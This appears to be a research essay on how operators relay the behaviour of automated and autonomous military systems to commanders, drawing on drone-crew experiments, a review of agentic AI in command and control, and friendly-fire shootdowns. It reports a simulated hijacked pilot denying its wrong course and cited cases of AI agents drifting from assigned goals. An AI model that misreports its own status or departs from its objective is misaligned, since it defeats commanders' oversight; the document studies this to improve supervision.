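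The episode also shows how listeners can mistake a hypothetical event for one that happened. Hamilton's audience took a hypothetical case for a simulation, and some headlines made it sound even more like a real attack. A similar mistake can happen in an operations room when an operator repeats a contractor's warning about what a system might do and the watch officer reports that the system did it. A commander needs to know whether the operator saw the behaviour, heard about it or fears it might happen.

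### Crews whose synthetic pilot failed

Field cases seldom record what the operators noticed and when. Researchers led by Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir and Nathan McNeese have studied this directly by having crews fly a simulated drone with a teammate they believed was artificial.

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, describes the most relevant experiment. Forty-four people, mostly students in their twenties, worked in 22 crews of two. In each crew, a navigator planned the route and a photographer took pictures of targets. The crews believed that software was flying the aircraft, but the pilot was a trained experimenter in another room, who used the limited vocabulary of a software pilot from an earlier study. Everyone communicated by text. Each crew flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, over two sessions a week or two apart.

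The researchers staged three kinds of trouble. Sometimes a display lost information, and the crew had to get the missing figures from a teammate. Sometimes the pilot failed as a teammate, by misunderstanding a message or by leaving for the next target before the photographer had finished. In the last ten minutes of the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying that it was going there. To deal with the hijacking, the navigator or photographer had to notice the wrong course and alert "intelligence", a role played by an experimenter, who would then abort the mission.

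This last task is the closest of the three to an operator's report because the crew could not fix the problem and had to tell somebody with more authority. It was easier than real life in one respect, because the experimenters had shown the navigators the forbidden waypoint during training and told them whom to alert. Crews still did worse against the hijacking than against either of the other kinds of failure. Over the ten missions they got better at handling blank displays but overcame fewer of the pilot's own failures, although the severity of those failures also varied from mission to mission.

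Each crew faced the hijacking only once, at the end of a seven-hour session and during the busiest mission. Some may have missed it because they were tired or absorbed in photographing targets. But those conditions are not unusual for a military watch, and the pilot's denial is a realistic difficulty because a hijacked machine can send false messages about itself. An operator who says that "the drone reports it is on course" should therefore also say whether anything other than the drone confirms it.

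#### What the better crews wrote to each other

The researchers sorted the 22 crews by performance and counted how often they volunteered information, such as a status update or a suggestion, and how often they asked for it. The best crews volunteered information about 1.2 times a minute when all was well, 1.6 times when a display failed and 2.0 times when the pilot failed by misunderstanding them. The weakest crews' rates were 0.9, 1.4 and 1.5, so they hardly distinguished between the two failures. The best crews also asked more questions as the failures became harder. The groups did not differ reliably in the total number of messages they sent, which suggests that the content of the messages mattered more than the number.

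The design accounts for some of this link, because crews could overcome the failures only by passing information, and the researchers ranked crews partly by how many failures they overcame. The pattern still shows who went quiet. In one strong crew's final mission, everyone wrote more during each failure, and the crew caught the hijacking. In a weak crew, the navigator wrote nothing while the pilot was malfunctioning, and the photographer apparently never noticed the hijacking, so a commander relying on that crew to report problems would not have heard about them.

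McNeese and colleagues also measured the crews' trust with a questionnaire after the fourth mission and again after the tenth. Trust in the pilot fell in strong, middling and weak crews alike, and the weak crews trusted it least. Weak and middling crews also reported lower trust in their human teammates. The experiment cannot show whether distrust made crews perform badly or bad performance made them distrustful. But operators who have already lost confidence in a system, or in each other, might well report it differently the next time it behaves oddly, and a commander seldom knows whether the operator making the report has lost that confidence.

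#### Does it matter that the teammate is a machine?

*Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) describes an earlier version of the task, in which experimenters told some crews that their third member, the pilot, was a person elsewhere and others that it was a synthetic agent, although it was always a person. The preliminary observation was that crews ignored the supposed agent and sent it terse messages. In a fuller comparison, with ten crews in each condition, those who believed the pilot was synthetic liked it more and sent it more suggestions, but planned less and took longer to get good photographs. Merely believing that a teammate is a machine can apparently change what people say, but does not always make them say less.

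*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on people who control ships from a distance, reports that teams of people and machines score significantly lower than all-human teams on shared awareness of unexpected events. This finding comes from drone studies like these, so it adds no evidence from boats. One of the group's own experiments complicates this finding. Ten crews flew with a synthetic pilot, ten with a human volunteer, and ten with an experimenter who followed a script for asking the right questions at the right moments. The crews with the synthetic pilot overcame staged problems about as well as those with the volunteer. Both sets of crews did worse than those with the experimenter.

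That result is encouraging for a commander, because a watch officer can also ask questions on cue. Asking "Has anyone confirmed the drone's position from another source?" might have helped a tired photographer notice the hijacking. But the experiment tested a scripted pilot inside the crew, not a watch officer outside it, and no crew in any of these studies had to persuade a commander of anything.

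### When the system may be right

In every case so far, somebody eventually found a fault or could have found one. Reports are hardest to make when a system does something unexpected that may be correct. An operator two decks away would have trouble telling whether a boat left formation to avoid a swimmer or because of a chart-reading error.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in software that helps to run operations. An agentic system receives an objective and works out how to pursue it, often over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools and remembering what it has done. One example is Agent Network, a programme the Pentagon announced in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing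 practices, mainly from American, British and NATO documents, and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system's objective stays fixed. They give a vignette for each assumption, a short fictional case in which an agentic system undermines it.

The sixth vignette, on fixed objectives, involves software that coordinates several levels of command and reorders priorities as a campaign changes. It may reorder them because new intelligence justifies the change, as its designers intended, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The new list is identical in both cases. Each change also triggers new orders at the levels below, so the uncertainty spreads down the chain of command, and the commander cannot tell which assumptions now lie behind the priorities.

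The vignette is a hypothetical used to make an argument. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred most of these difficulties from the properties of such systems and ran no tests of their own. The possibility has some experimental support, since they cite experiments in which AI agents gradually departed from their assigned goals during long tasks or under pressure. How often this would happen in a military system is unknown.

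In another of their vignettes, software maintains a shared picture of ships and aircraft from one watch to the next. It passes on its own earlier inferences along with what the sensors detected, without marking which is which, so an operator can hardly separate observation from conclusion in a report. The officer taking over might tell the commander that a vessel "is" hostile, believing that a sensor or a person had established it, when the software had only inferred it six hours earlier. The software's version hasn't changed, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again.

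#### What the logs can and cannot settle

Engineers can investigate afterwards by reading a log of the system's steps, including the sources it consulted and the tools it used. They can also replay a run with the recorded inputs, or alter individual items in the system's memory to see whether its behaviour changes. According to Richard and colleagues, a log shows which items the system used but not which of them caused the change in behaviour, and a replay reproduces only what the recording captured. They add that testing the memory properly requires a record of where each item came from, which developers seldom keep.

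All of this takes time that an operator may not have. Richard and colleagues' conditions for supervising such a system include enough time to intervene, and resemble the NATO group's conditions for meaningful human control. The research they cite on automation in general shows that greater automation usually improves routine performance and lightens the workload, but people then notice failures later and recover from them less well. Richard and colleagues did not assess how to test for good supervision, because that would require experiments on people, which were outside the scope of their review.

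The operator can still report what the software did and what happened just before. Suppose the software has moved a patrol boat from the harbour mouth to a supply ship. If the operator reports only that "the system has gone rogue", the commander may switch it off, which would be a mistake if the supply ship is in danger. A better report would be that the software moved the boat at 14:05, that nobody ordered it to, and that a new intelligence message about the supply ship had arrived at 14:02. The operator may not know whether the move was sensible, but the commander may be able to tell at once, knowing whether the harbour mouth or the supply ship matters more to the operation.

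## What went wrong between operators and commanders in past shootdowns?

The fullest records of what operators told commanders in an emergency come from cases in which warships and missile batteries fired on friendly or civilian aircraft. The crews were using highly automated air defence systems, not autonomous boats or drones. Computers tracked aircraft, helped to classify them and guided the missiles, while people were supposed to decide whether to fire. Investigators interviewed the crews, and sometimes recovered recorded data, to establish who said what and when. The published accounts of the 2025 drone boat failures contain no comparable evidence.

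These cases cannot show how often reports fail. When an operator speaks up in time and nobody fires, there is usually nothing to investigate.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

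The Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines a warship's radar, computers and missiles and records much of what they do. A Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared those recordings with the crew's testimony. The recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending a civilian code in reply to the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which signals aircraft for a coded reply to recognise friendly ones.

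The crew's reports did not match the recordings. Early on, the identification operator reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, but the recordings contain no such reply from the airliner. The operator had probably left his equipment trained on the airport and picked up a military aircraft there. Later, the operator who kept the team's tactical picture repeatedly announced that the airliner was descending.

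Captain Will Rogers was in the combat information center, where a warship's crew combine sensor data and control the weapons. Based on these reports, he believed an F-14 was descending towards his ship and ignoring its radio warnings. He told the admiral commanding US forces in the Gulf that he intended to fire if the aircraft kept coming, and the admiral agreed, provided the ship warned it first.

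One officer did tell Rogers that the aircraft was "possible comair", meaning a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The officer's doubt was correct, but he raised only a possibility, while Rogers was hearing repeated and specific reports of a descending fighter. Reading the aircraft's true altitude aloud would have given Rogers a reason to take the warning seriously.

#### Why the crew reported a descent

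Fogarty's report attributed the false altitude to "scenario fulfillment". It concluded that once the crew had heard "F-14", the operator distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors aboard another American ship, the USS Stark. But "scenario fulfillment" describes the mistake better than it explains it. Recordings don't show what a crew expected, and almost any error that matched the crew's fears could be given the same label afterwards.

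The psychologist Gary Klein recounts another explanation in *Sources of Power* (1998), involving the number that Aegis gave to each aircraft it tracked. The airliner was 4474 at first. The system then switched it to 4131, a number that another ship had assigned, and 4474 passed to a US Navy jet that was descending. If Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator who looked up that number could have truthfully answered that it was descending. On this account nobody distorted anything, because the question and the answer concerned different aircraft. However, the jet was about a hundred miles away, so its range should have looked wrong to anyone who read it. A mistaken lookup also explains one false altitude more easily than a series of them.

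The display may also have contributed. It gave altitude as a number without showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to remember the last figure and compare. That would make mistakes more likely, but not specifically mistakes that made the aircraft seem more dangerous. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, wrote in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in 1989 that he had judged the aircraft harmless. His ship had different equipment and was not fighting gunboats, so comparing the two ships can't show whether the display, the stress or the expectation mattered most.

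These explanations are compatible. A lookup of the wrong track might have produced the first false altitude, and a crew that expected an attack might then have repeated it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended Rogers by arguing that he could hardly protect his ship and also clear up every ambiguity in the time available. Rogers did not have time for an inquiry, but he might have had time to hear two altitudes and a range. "Descending" was the operator's conclusion, and the figures behind it would have exposed either a misreading or a lookup of the wrong aircraft.

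### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, and a friendly pilot fired on a third battery.

#### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. The Patriot battery guarding the base classified the second jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen aboard. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), American investigators concluded that the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working. The British inquiry also criticised the battery's rules for opening fire and Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles.

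The operators passed on what the machine showed them, so the lieutenant in charge believed a missile was coming at the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide and lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace.

Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, argues that a deliberate pause could have prevented the deaths, because nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area. During that time, Patriot might have corrected its classification, or the crew might have checked the track by other means. One objection is that a crew facing a real missile cannot safely wait, and a Patriot platoon leader he quotes said that crews were trained to "just react". Shukla's argument is convincing in this case because the threat was unlikely, but a pause would have been more useful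 to a crew that had somebody to call.

#### The F-16

Two days later, the pilot of an American F-16 got a cockpit warning that a radar on the ground had locked on to him. The warning was accurate, but he mistook the radar for an enemy's and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The pilot was both the operator and the person deciding to fire, so he did not report the warning to a commander before he fired.

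#### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot crew saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile, but no such missile existed. Patriot radars working close together could interfere with one another and produce false tracks, and the crew could not see this flaw from their screens.

Paul Scharre describes what followed in *Army of None* (2018). The launchers were on standby and could not fire. The officer in charge ordered the crew to bring them to "ready", intending to prepare for an engagement. But the system was in automatic mode, so it would fire at a target that met its criteria unless somebody stopped it. Two missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready. They shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

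The crew carried out the order correctly. In a mode that required a person to approve each shot, "ready" would have meant preparing to fire, but in automatic mode it amounted to permission to fire. A crew member could have replied "we're in automatic, so they will launch" in a few seconds, but only after noticing that the officer might not have the mode in mind. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would not have encouraged anyone to interrupt.

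### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles over the Red Sea at US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The two crew of the first jet ejected before the missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation report a year later. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cited too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for a subordinate speaking up and persisting when a superior seems about to make a mistake.

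The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, ran air and missile defence for the strike group, while an officer on the Truman controlled the fighters. Both worked under what the Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate commander acts on their own judgement unless a superior intervenes. A superior who hears a confusing report and waits for more information has therefore, in effect, approved whatever is happening.

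#### Faults that the new watch did not know about

The cruiser's IFF had been failing for weeks. The watch officer's logbook, which Shukla cites from the investigation, recorded an average of eleven failures a day in the final week, when there should have been none. In the five hours before the shootdown, the crew reset the equipment after five more failures and reported none of them up the chain of command. The strike group's standing orders required every American unit to have fully working IFF.

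TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators found several kinds of failure, including out-of-date IFF data on the display, missing replies, and tracks that spiralled. A crew that has reset the equipment dozens of times to fix such failures may well stop thinking of another one as worth reporting.

Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to automatically share their positions and identities, was also unreliable. It was down from about six that evening until just after nine, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A third system, which lets ships combine their radar data, had known problems too.

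While the jets were flying back, a new watch took over in the Gettysburg's combat information center. Nobody had told its members that the IFF was malfunctioning, although the failures were recorded in a logbook aboard the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the returning jets appeared on the new watch's screens as unknown contacts.

An invented example shows how much that knowledge mattered. Suppose that, before the IFF check, the odds are ten to one that a contact is a friendly jet and not a missile. A missile never replies. If the equipment works properly and only 2% of friendly jets fail to reply, silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a jet. The odds become five to one in favour of a missile, a probability of about 83%. If the equipment is faulty and misses half of all friendly replies, silence is only twice as likely from a missile. The odds then still favour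 a jet, by five to one, and the probability of a missile is about 17%.

Hodges had other evidence, and nobody knows the real percentages. But an officer who believed the IFF was working would give a missing reply far more weight than one who knew about the logbook. According to Air Force Times, investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

The press accounts do not quite agree on whether the strike group knew about the cruiser's IFF problems. Shukla's analysis says it was unaware of them. Air Force Times says it had left a series of IFF failures essentially unaddressed, which suggests that it had heard about at least some. If the strike group never heard, reporting broke down aboard the cruiser, but if it heard and did nothing, operators had less reason to report the next failure.

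#### An empty sky that wasn't empty

The new watch on the Gettysburg also wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, although several fighters, tankers and a radar aircraft were still flying. Anyone who believed that would naturally suspect a new contact approaching the ships.

The belief had several sources. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and took no part in planning that day's strike on Houthi forces in Yemen. Its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. According to Shukla, the slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which responsibility for a target would pass between ships and aircraft.

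The Houthis answered the strike sooner than expected, with drones and cruise missiles, and the strike group assigned some of the returning strike jets to defend the ships. Hodges told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. So the captain did report at least one concern that night, but it was about the use of the jets, not the state of his ship's IFF.

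The ship's radar picture was also incomplete. TWZ reports that the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage while a helicopter was landing, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

#### About a minute to the first missile

The Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks at 23:23, according to Shukla's chronology. The officer responsible for air defence, the tactical action officer (who directs the ship's weapons for the captain) and Hodges took part in the decision to fire. They took the tracks for anti-ship cruise missiles. At 23:24 the ship announced by radio that it was "engaging track GB121 with birds", meaning surface-to-air missiles, and fired the first one in self-defence. It fired the second about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times puts both launches about a minute later than Shukla does.

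The first jet was flying at 300 knots and 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so people on the Truman were expecting the aircraft that the Gettysburg was about to shoot down. The radio call gave listeners a track number and a weapon. An officer on the carrier would have had to find the track on a display, work out which aircraft it was and object within seconds. A call such as "Unknown aircraft approaching the carrier, no IFF reply" would have given the approach controllers a better chance of recognising their own jet, if they were listening to that circuit.

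A helicopter was approaching the Gettysburg's deck at the same moment, and nobody had told its crew that the ship was about to fire. The flash of the first launch flooded their night-vision goggles. The ship waved them off to one side, then fired the second missile while they were still close by.

#### Who knew, and what did they say?

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators concluded that people across the strike group knew enough, and had enough time, to stop the shootdown but did not use forceful backup. The investigators also criticised "ineffective communication and informality" among the strike group's commanders and staff, and said physiological and psychological factors may have made the situation harder to understand. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other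 mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), crew members at several levels failed to notice warning signs or voice concerns, and relied too much on the ship's technology.

This finding seems harsh for the first missile, because there was only about a minute between detection and launch, and the information was scattered among people on different ships. An approach controller knew where one jet was, the previous watch knew about the IFF fault, and the fighter controllers knew who was still airborne. They knew enough together, but not necessarily individually. The finding is much easier to accept for the IFF fault, because the crew had weeks to report it.

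Months before the Navy released its report, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed version in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Citing unnamed sources, he wrote that one operator on the Gettysburg had received a correct IFF reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when it detected the jet again, somebody labelled it an incoming missile. If his account is right, the crew had already identified the jet, but the identification did not carry over to the new track.

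Eyer also wrote that an electronic warfare operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions. The operator apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer system. Eyer thought telling Hodges aloud might have averted the disaster. According to the blog Navy Matters (2025), however, the operator also called "friendly" over the internal voice circuit, but the officers who could have intervened did not take it in amid the noise.

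Neither version is confirmed. The accounts of the investigation in TWZ, Air Force Times and Task & Purpose mention neither the button nor the voice call, and the redactions may hide both. The lesson depends on which version is true. An operator who only pressed a button may have trusted the system to deliver the message, whereas one who spoke and got no answer needed to keep repeating it until somebody replied.

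Another of Eyer's claims better fits the official finding on forceful backup. He wrote that a woman on the carrier announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but was not persistent or forceful enough to be heard. Her warning resembles the "possible comair" warning on the Vincennes in 1988, although the captain did acknowledge that one.

#### Was the captain's decision reasonable?

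Hodges had some grounds for firing, since a captain who waits too long for one more check could lose the ship. The strike group had been under attack for hours, and ships had already fired at incoming missiles that evening. Eyer wrote that in such conditions, defending ships must destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

The investigators nevertheless called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it against everything available to Hodges, including the known condition of his equipment, which he could have understood and allowed for. That is a fair standard for a captain's responsibility, but it is stricter than asking what a sensible person would have done with the reports Hodges actually received. The investigators also said that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team "was unable to help him regain it". The new watch did not know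 about the fault, so it could not correct him about it.

Eyer had warned that the Navy might blame one captain and leave wider problems alone. The report blamed Hodges most, but it also found that action at multiple levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the report, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. He thought an accurate assessment would have inspired "a questioning attitude", but he could hardly have made one without hearing about the failures that the cruiser's crew were resetting and not reporting.

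#### "Stop shooting at us"

At 23:25, the strike group's legal officer noticed that a supposed enemy cruise missile was showing as a friendly track. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread across the strike group that this might be friendly fire (Navy code word "Bittersweet").

The battle watch captain, who ran the strike group's operations for the admiral during that shift, had the authority to stop the shooting. Air Force Times quotes the investigators as finding that this officer did not order anyone to break off, hold fire or cease fire "for almost five minutes". TWZ adds that there was confusion about what the Gettysburg was shooting at and that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Both accounts can be true if other people were calling for a cease-fire while the battle watch captain was not.

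The five minutes probably made no difference to the first two jets, because the second missile left the ship about 40 seconds after the first. They mattered for the aircraft still flying, including a third Super Hornet that the Gettysburg had marked as a target but never fired on. The investigation found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. For that to happen, somebody would have had to recognise the mistake and contact the Gettysburg in well under a minute.

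"Stop shooting at us" has the urgency that earlier warnings lacked, and it makes a clear demand. As quoted, it does not identify the aircraft or the ship firing at it, and an officer who heard it might have spent time trying to find out. But nobody needed those details to order every ship to hold fire while the strike group checked. Such an order is risky during a missile attack, because a real missile might get through and a captain could still need permission to defend the ship against it. Even so, by 23:25 the battle watch captain had enough to act on without knowing the cause, because the strike group had a friendly track where a missile should have been and someone saying that Americans were under fire.

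The airmen's complaints later reached social media after a third party posted accounts they had shared with squadron mates. Investigators found that the crews were upset because they saw no action to prevent another shootdown and no accountability for this one.

### Which link broke?

The five cases broke down at different points on the path from machine to operator to commander and back.

| Case | What the machine showed | What the decision-maker understood | Where the exchange failed |
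|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A fighter descending towards the ship | Operator to commander |
| Patriot and the Tornado | An anti-radiation missile | The same | Machine to operator |
| F-16 and the Patriot radar | A ground radar locked on | An enemy radar | Machine to operator: the pilot could not tell whose radar it was |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | A missile to prepare for | Machine to operator, then commander to operator |
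| Gettysburg | Contacts that a faulty IFF had not identified | Incoming cruise missiles | All three |

Better reporting by operators would have helped most on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, where somebody had correct information that did not reach the captain in a usable form. It would have helped less in the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew reported what their machine showed and nothing on their screens contradicted it. They could still have said "the system classifies it as a missile", to distinguish the system's classification from an established fact, but their lieutenant would have needed another source to check it against.

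The Gettysburg case differs from the others because the most important report was due long before the emergency. At the change of watch, an operator could have told the colleague taking over, "don't trust the IFF, it has failed five times tonight." By 23:24, the same operator would have had to interrupt three officers who believed a missile was about to hit them.

Of the five cases, the F/A-18 case is the closest to one involving an autonomous system, because nobody pressed a button to fire. The officer gave a fatal order that would have been safe if the system had been in a different mode. A commander who tells the crew of an autonomous boat to release its safety lock runs the same risk unless the operator has first reported which mode the boat is in.

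## Why do known faults not reach the people who could fix them?

Warnings about faults can fail even when there is plenty of time to give and consider them. The Gettysburg's crew had weeks to report their failing IFF, and for most of that time nobody was attacking them. Slow reports should be easier to get right than urgent ones, because the person who notices a fault can check it and write it down, and the reader has time to think. But people had described weaknesses in Patriot and Aegis, sometimes years before those weaknesses contributed to deaths, and some of their warnings got no further than a supervisor, while others reached senior officials, who left the fault in place.

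### Three theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex means that the parts affect one another in ways operators cannot easily follow, and tightly coupled means that there is so little slack that a small failure spreads before anyone can stop it. An organisation needs central authority to stop the failure quickly and local experts who are free to act to understand it, but it cannot fully have both. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the example of a false alarm in 1979, when training data entered an American missile-warning computer just as a circuit briefly failed, and the system reported a major Soviet attack.

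Researchers who study high reliability organizations are more hopeful. They looked at American aircraft carriers and submarines, which had excellent safety records despite their dangerous equipment. They attributed those records to habits such as deferring to experienced operators, learning from failures, and letting authority move up or down as the situation required.

Ding thinks both theories start too late, because they examine what armed forces do with a system after receiving it. By that point, designers have already made most of the decisions that affect safety (70 to 90 percent of them, by one estimate for military aviation). Military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials settle the requirements, a contractor writes the program, and operators try it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding proposes an alternative, which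 he calls software development lifecycle theory.

The theories imply different histories for a warning.

| Theory | Where the accident comes from | What should have happened to earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Parts of the system interact in a way that nobody foresaw | Nobody could have given a specific one |
| High reliability organizations | The unit using the system fails to learn, train or listen | Someone knew, and better training or a new procedure would have dealt with it |
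| Software development lifecycle | Designers did not hear from operators in time | Operators or testers knew, but a remedy required a redesign that came too late or cost too much |

Ding acknowledges that most accidents fit more than one theory. Warnings given before an accident are therefore especially useful for choosing between the theories, because hindsight cannot have shaped their content.

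### Patriot: the paper from 1992

When the US Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had borrowed its logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would get in the way. But crews used the automatic mode against Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1991, and the Army came to rely on it after the war.

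In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes warning the people developing the system and its training in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble. He set out the research in an unpublished paper, but "got nowhere". After the shootdowns of 2003, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

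This is Hawley's own recollection, and a general warning about automation is easy to match to an accident afterwards. But there were also more specific warnings. Hawley writes that some of the same kinds of incidents had occurred in operational tests before 2003. Ding cites Paul Scharre's finding that testers had identified the risk that Patriot would misidentify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the error that killed the Tornado's crew. Nobody had corrected the problem, and the Army had not included it in operators' training.

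Perrow's theory doesn't explain this failure well, because testers had foreseen it. It better explains the F/A-18 case, because the interference between Patriot radars would have been hard to discover during development.

The omission from training supports the high reliability theory. The Army could have told crews about a known misclassification, or kept them out of automatic mode when many friendly aircraft were flying, without any new software. Instead, according to Hawley, it gave crews less training after 1991 and assigned less experienced people to them. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

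Ding answers that even an experienced crew would have had too little time and information to overrule the machine. That is probably true of a crew seeing the problem for the first time, but a crew that had trained on the same false alarm would at least have known to doubt it. His theory is better at explaining why the misclassification was still in the software.

### The fault that everyone knew about

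Patriot's trouble with IFF was already known. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the IFF system, Mode IV, had "performed very poorly" in Iraq. Its task force had expected this because the same thing had happened in many training exercises. The task force was "puzzled" that the deficiency had never attracted enough support for a proper repair.

The scale of the operation made the weakness more dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions past some 60 Patriot units. The task force thought this could have produced millions of sightings of friendly aircraft, so a fault that misidentified only one in a million could still cause several mistakes. Anyone who saw IFF fail a few times in an exercise, with no lives at stake, might reasonably have thought the failures tolerable.

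Ding attributes the lack of a repair to how Patriot was developed. Raytheon, the main contractor, won a contract in 1985 to modernise the software, and operators' feedback came at the end of each cycle. This explains part of the problem, but IFF also depends on equipment in the aircraft, and the task force said that the identification problem went beyond Patriot. A repair would have required the Army, the Air Force, the Navy and allied forces to act together. A fault can persist because it belongs to several organisations and no single manager has to answer for it, a possibility that gets little attention in any of the three theories. The task force's published summary does not settle the matter. The full report is classified, and the task force warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

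Raytheon's spokesman told SpaceNews that the task force's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may well be correct, but it doesn't answer the task force's criticism that the design itself was a poor match for the war. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

The Army did act on the shootdowns. The general in charge of its air defence centre asked the U.S. Army Research Laboratory to study human performance alongside the official inquiry. According to Hawley, the Army then added oversight of decisions to fire, included similar incidents in training, and taught crews to question how the system had classified a track. It did not substantially lengthen the training.

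### Aegis: the indicator that an engineer asked for

In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, which was developing Aegis, wanted the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such equipment and knew how hard it was to compare altitudes from memory in combat. He told Ding that he ended up "literally screaming" at his boss. RCA left the indicator out, and the Vincennes still lacked it in 1988.

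RCA had reasons for refusing, some of which Jaffe considers valid. The display had little space, more information might overload the operator, and the shape of the radar beam could make the calculation unreliable. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the indicator. Jaffe believes the Navy never asked because its advice came from senior officers in the project office who had not operated such systems. Navy reviewers discussed the software requirements with RCA's engineers only once, in a meeting that lasted a few hours.

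This strongly supports Ding's theory if Jaffe's memory is accurate. But Jaffe gave the interview in 2023, nearly fifty years after the argument and long after the shootdown had made his side look right. The indicator also might not have saved the airliner. If the crew looked up the wrong track number, as Gary Klein's account suggests, a working indicator would have correctly shown that the other aircraft was descending, and the captain might have become even more confident. Ding replies that Aegis should also have alerted the crew when it reassigned a track number.

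Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), provide better evidence of a warning before the accident. They finished their interviews on weapons testing in March 1988, four months before the shootdown, and published their findings three weeks after it. They found that crews in Aegis trials could work out the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks. Such trials would be unlikely to reveal how operators read a display when surprised.

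The official inquiry did little to show the designers what to change. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in its 153 pages and none to RCA. An expert on military accidents told him that operators usually staff such inquiries and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials.

### Dhahran: a warning without a number

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

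The computer counted time in tenths of a second, then converted the count into seconds to predict where to look for the missile next. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 binary digits. Each tenth of a second therefore came out short by a little under a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours the computer had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the total error was about a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel hundreds of metres.

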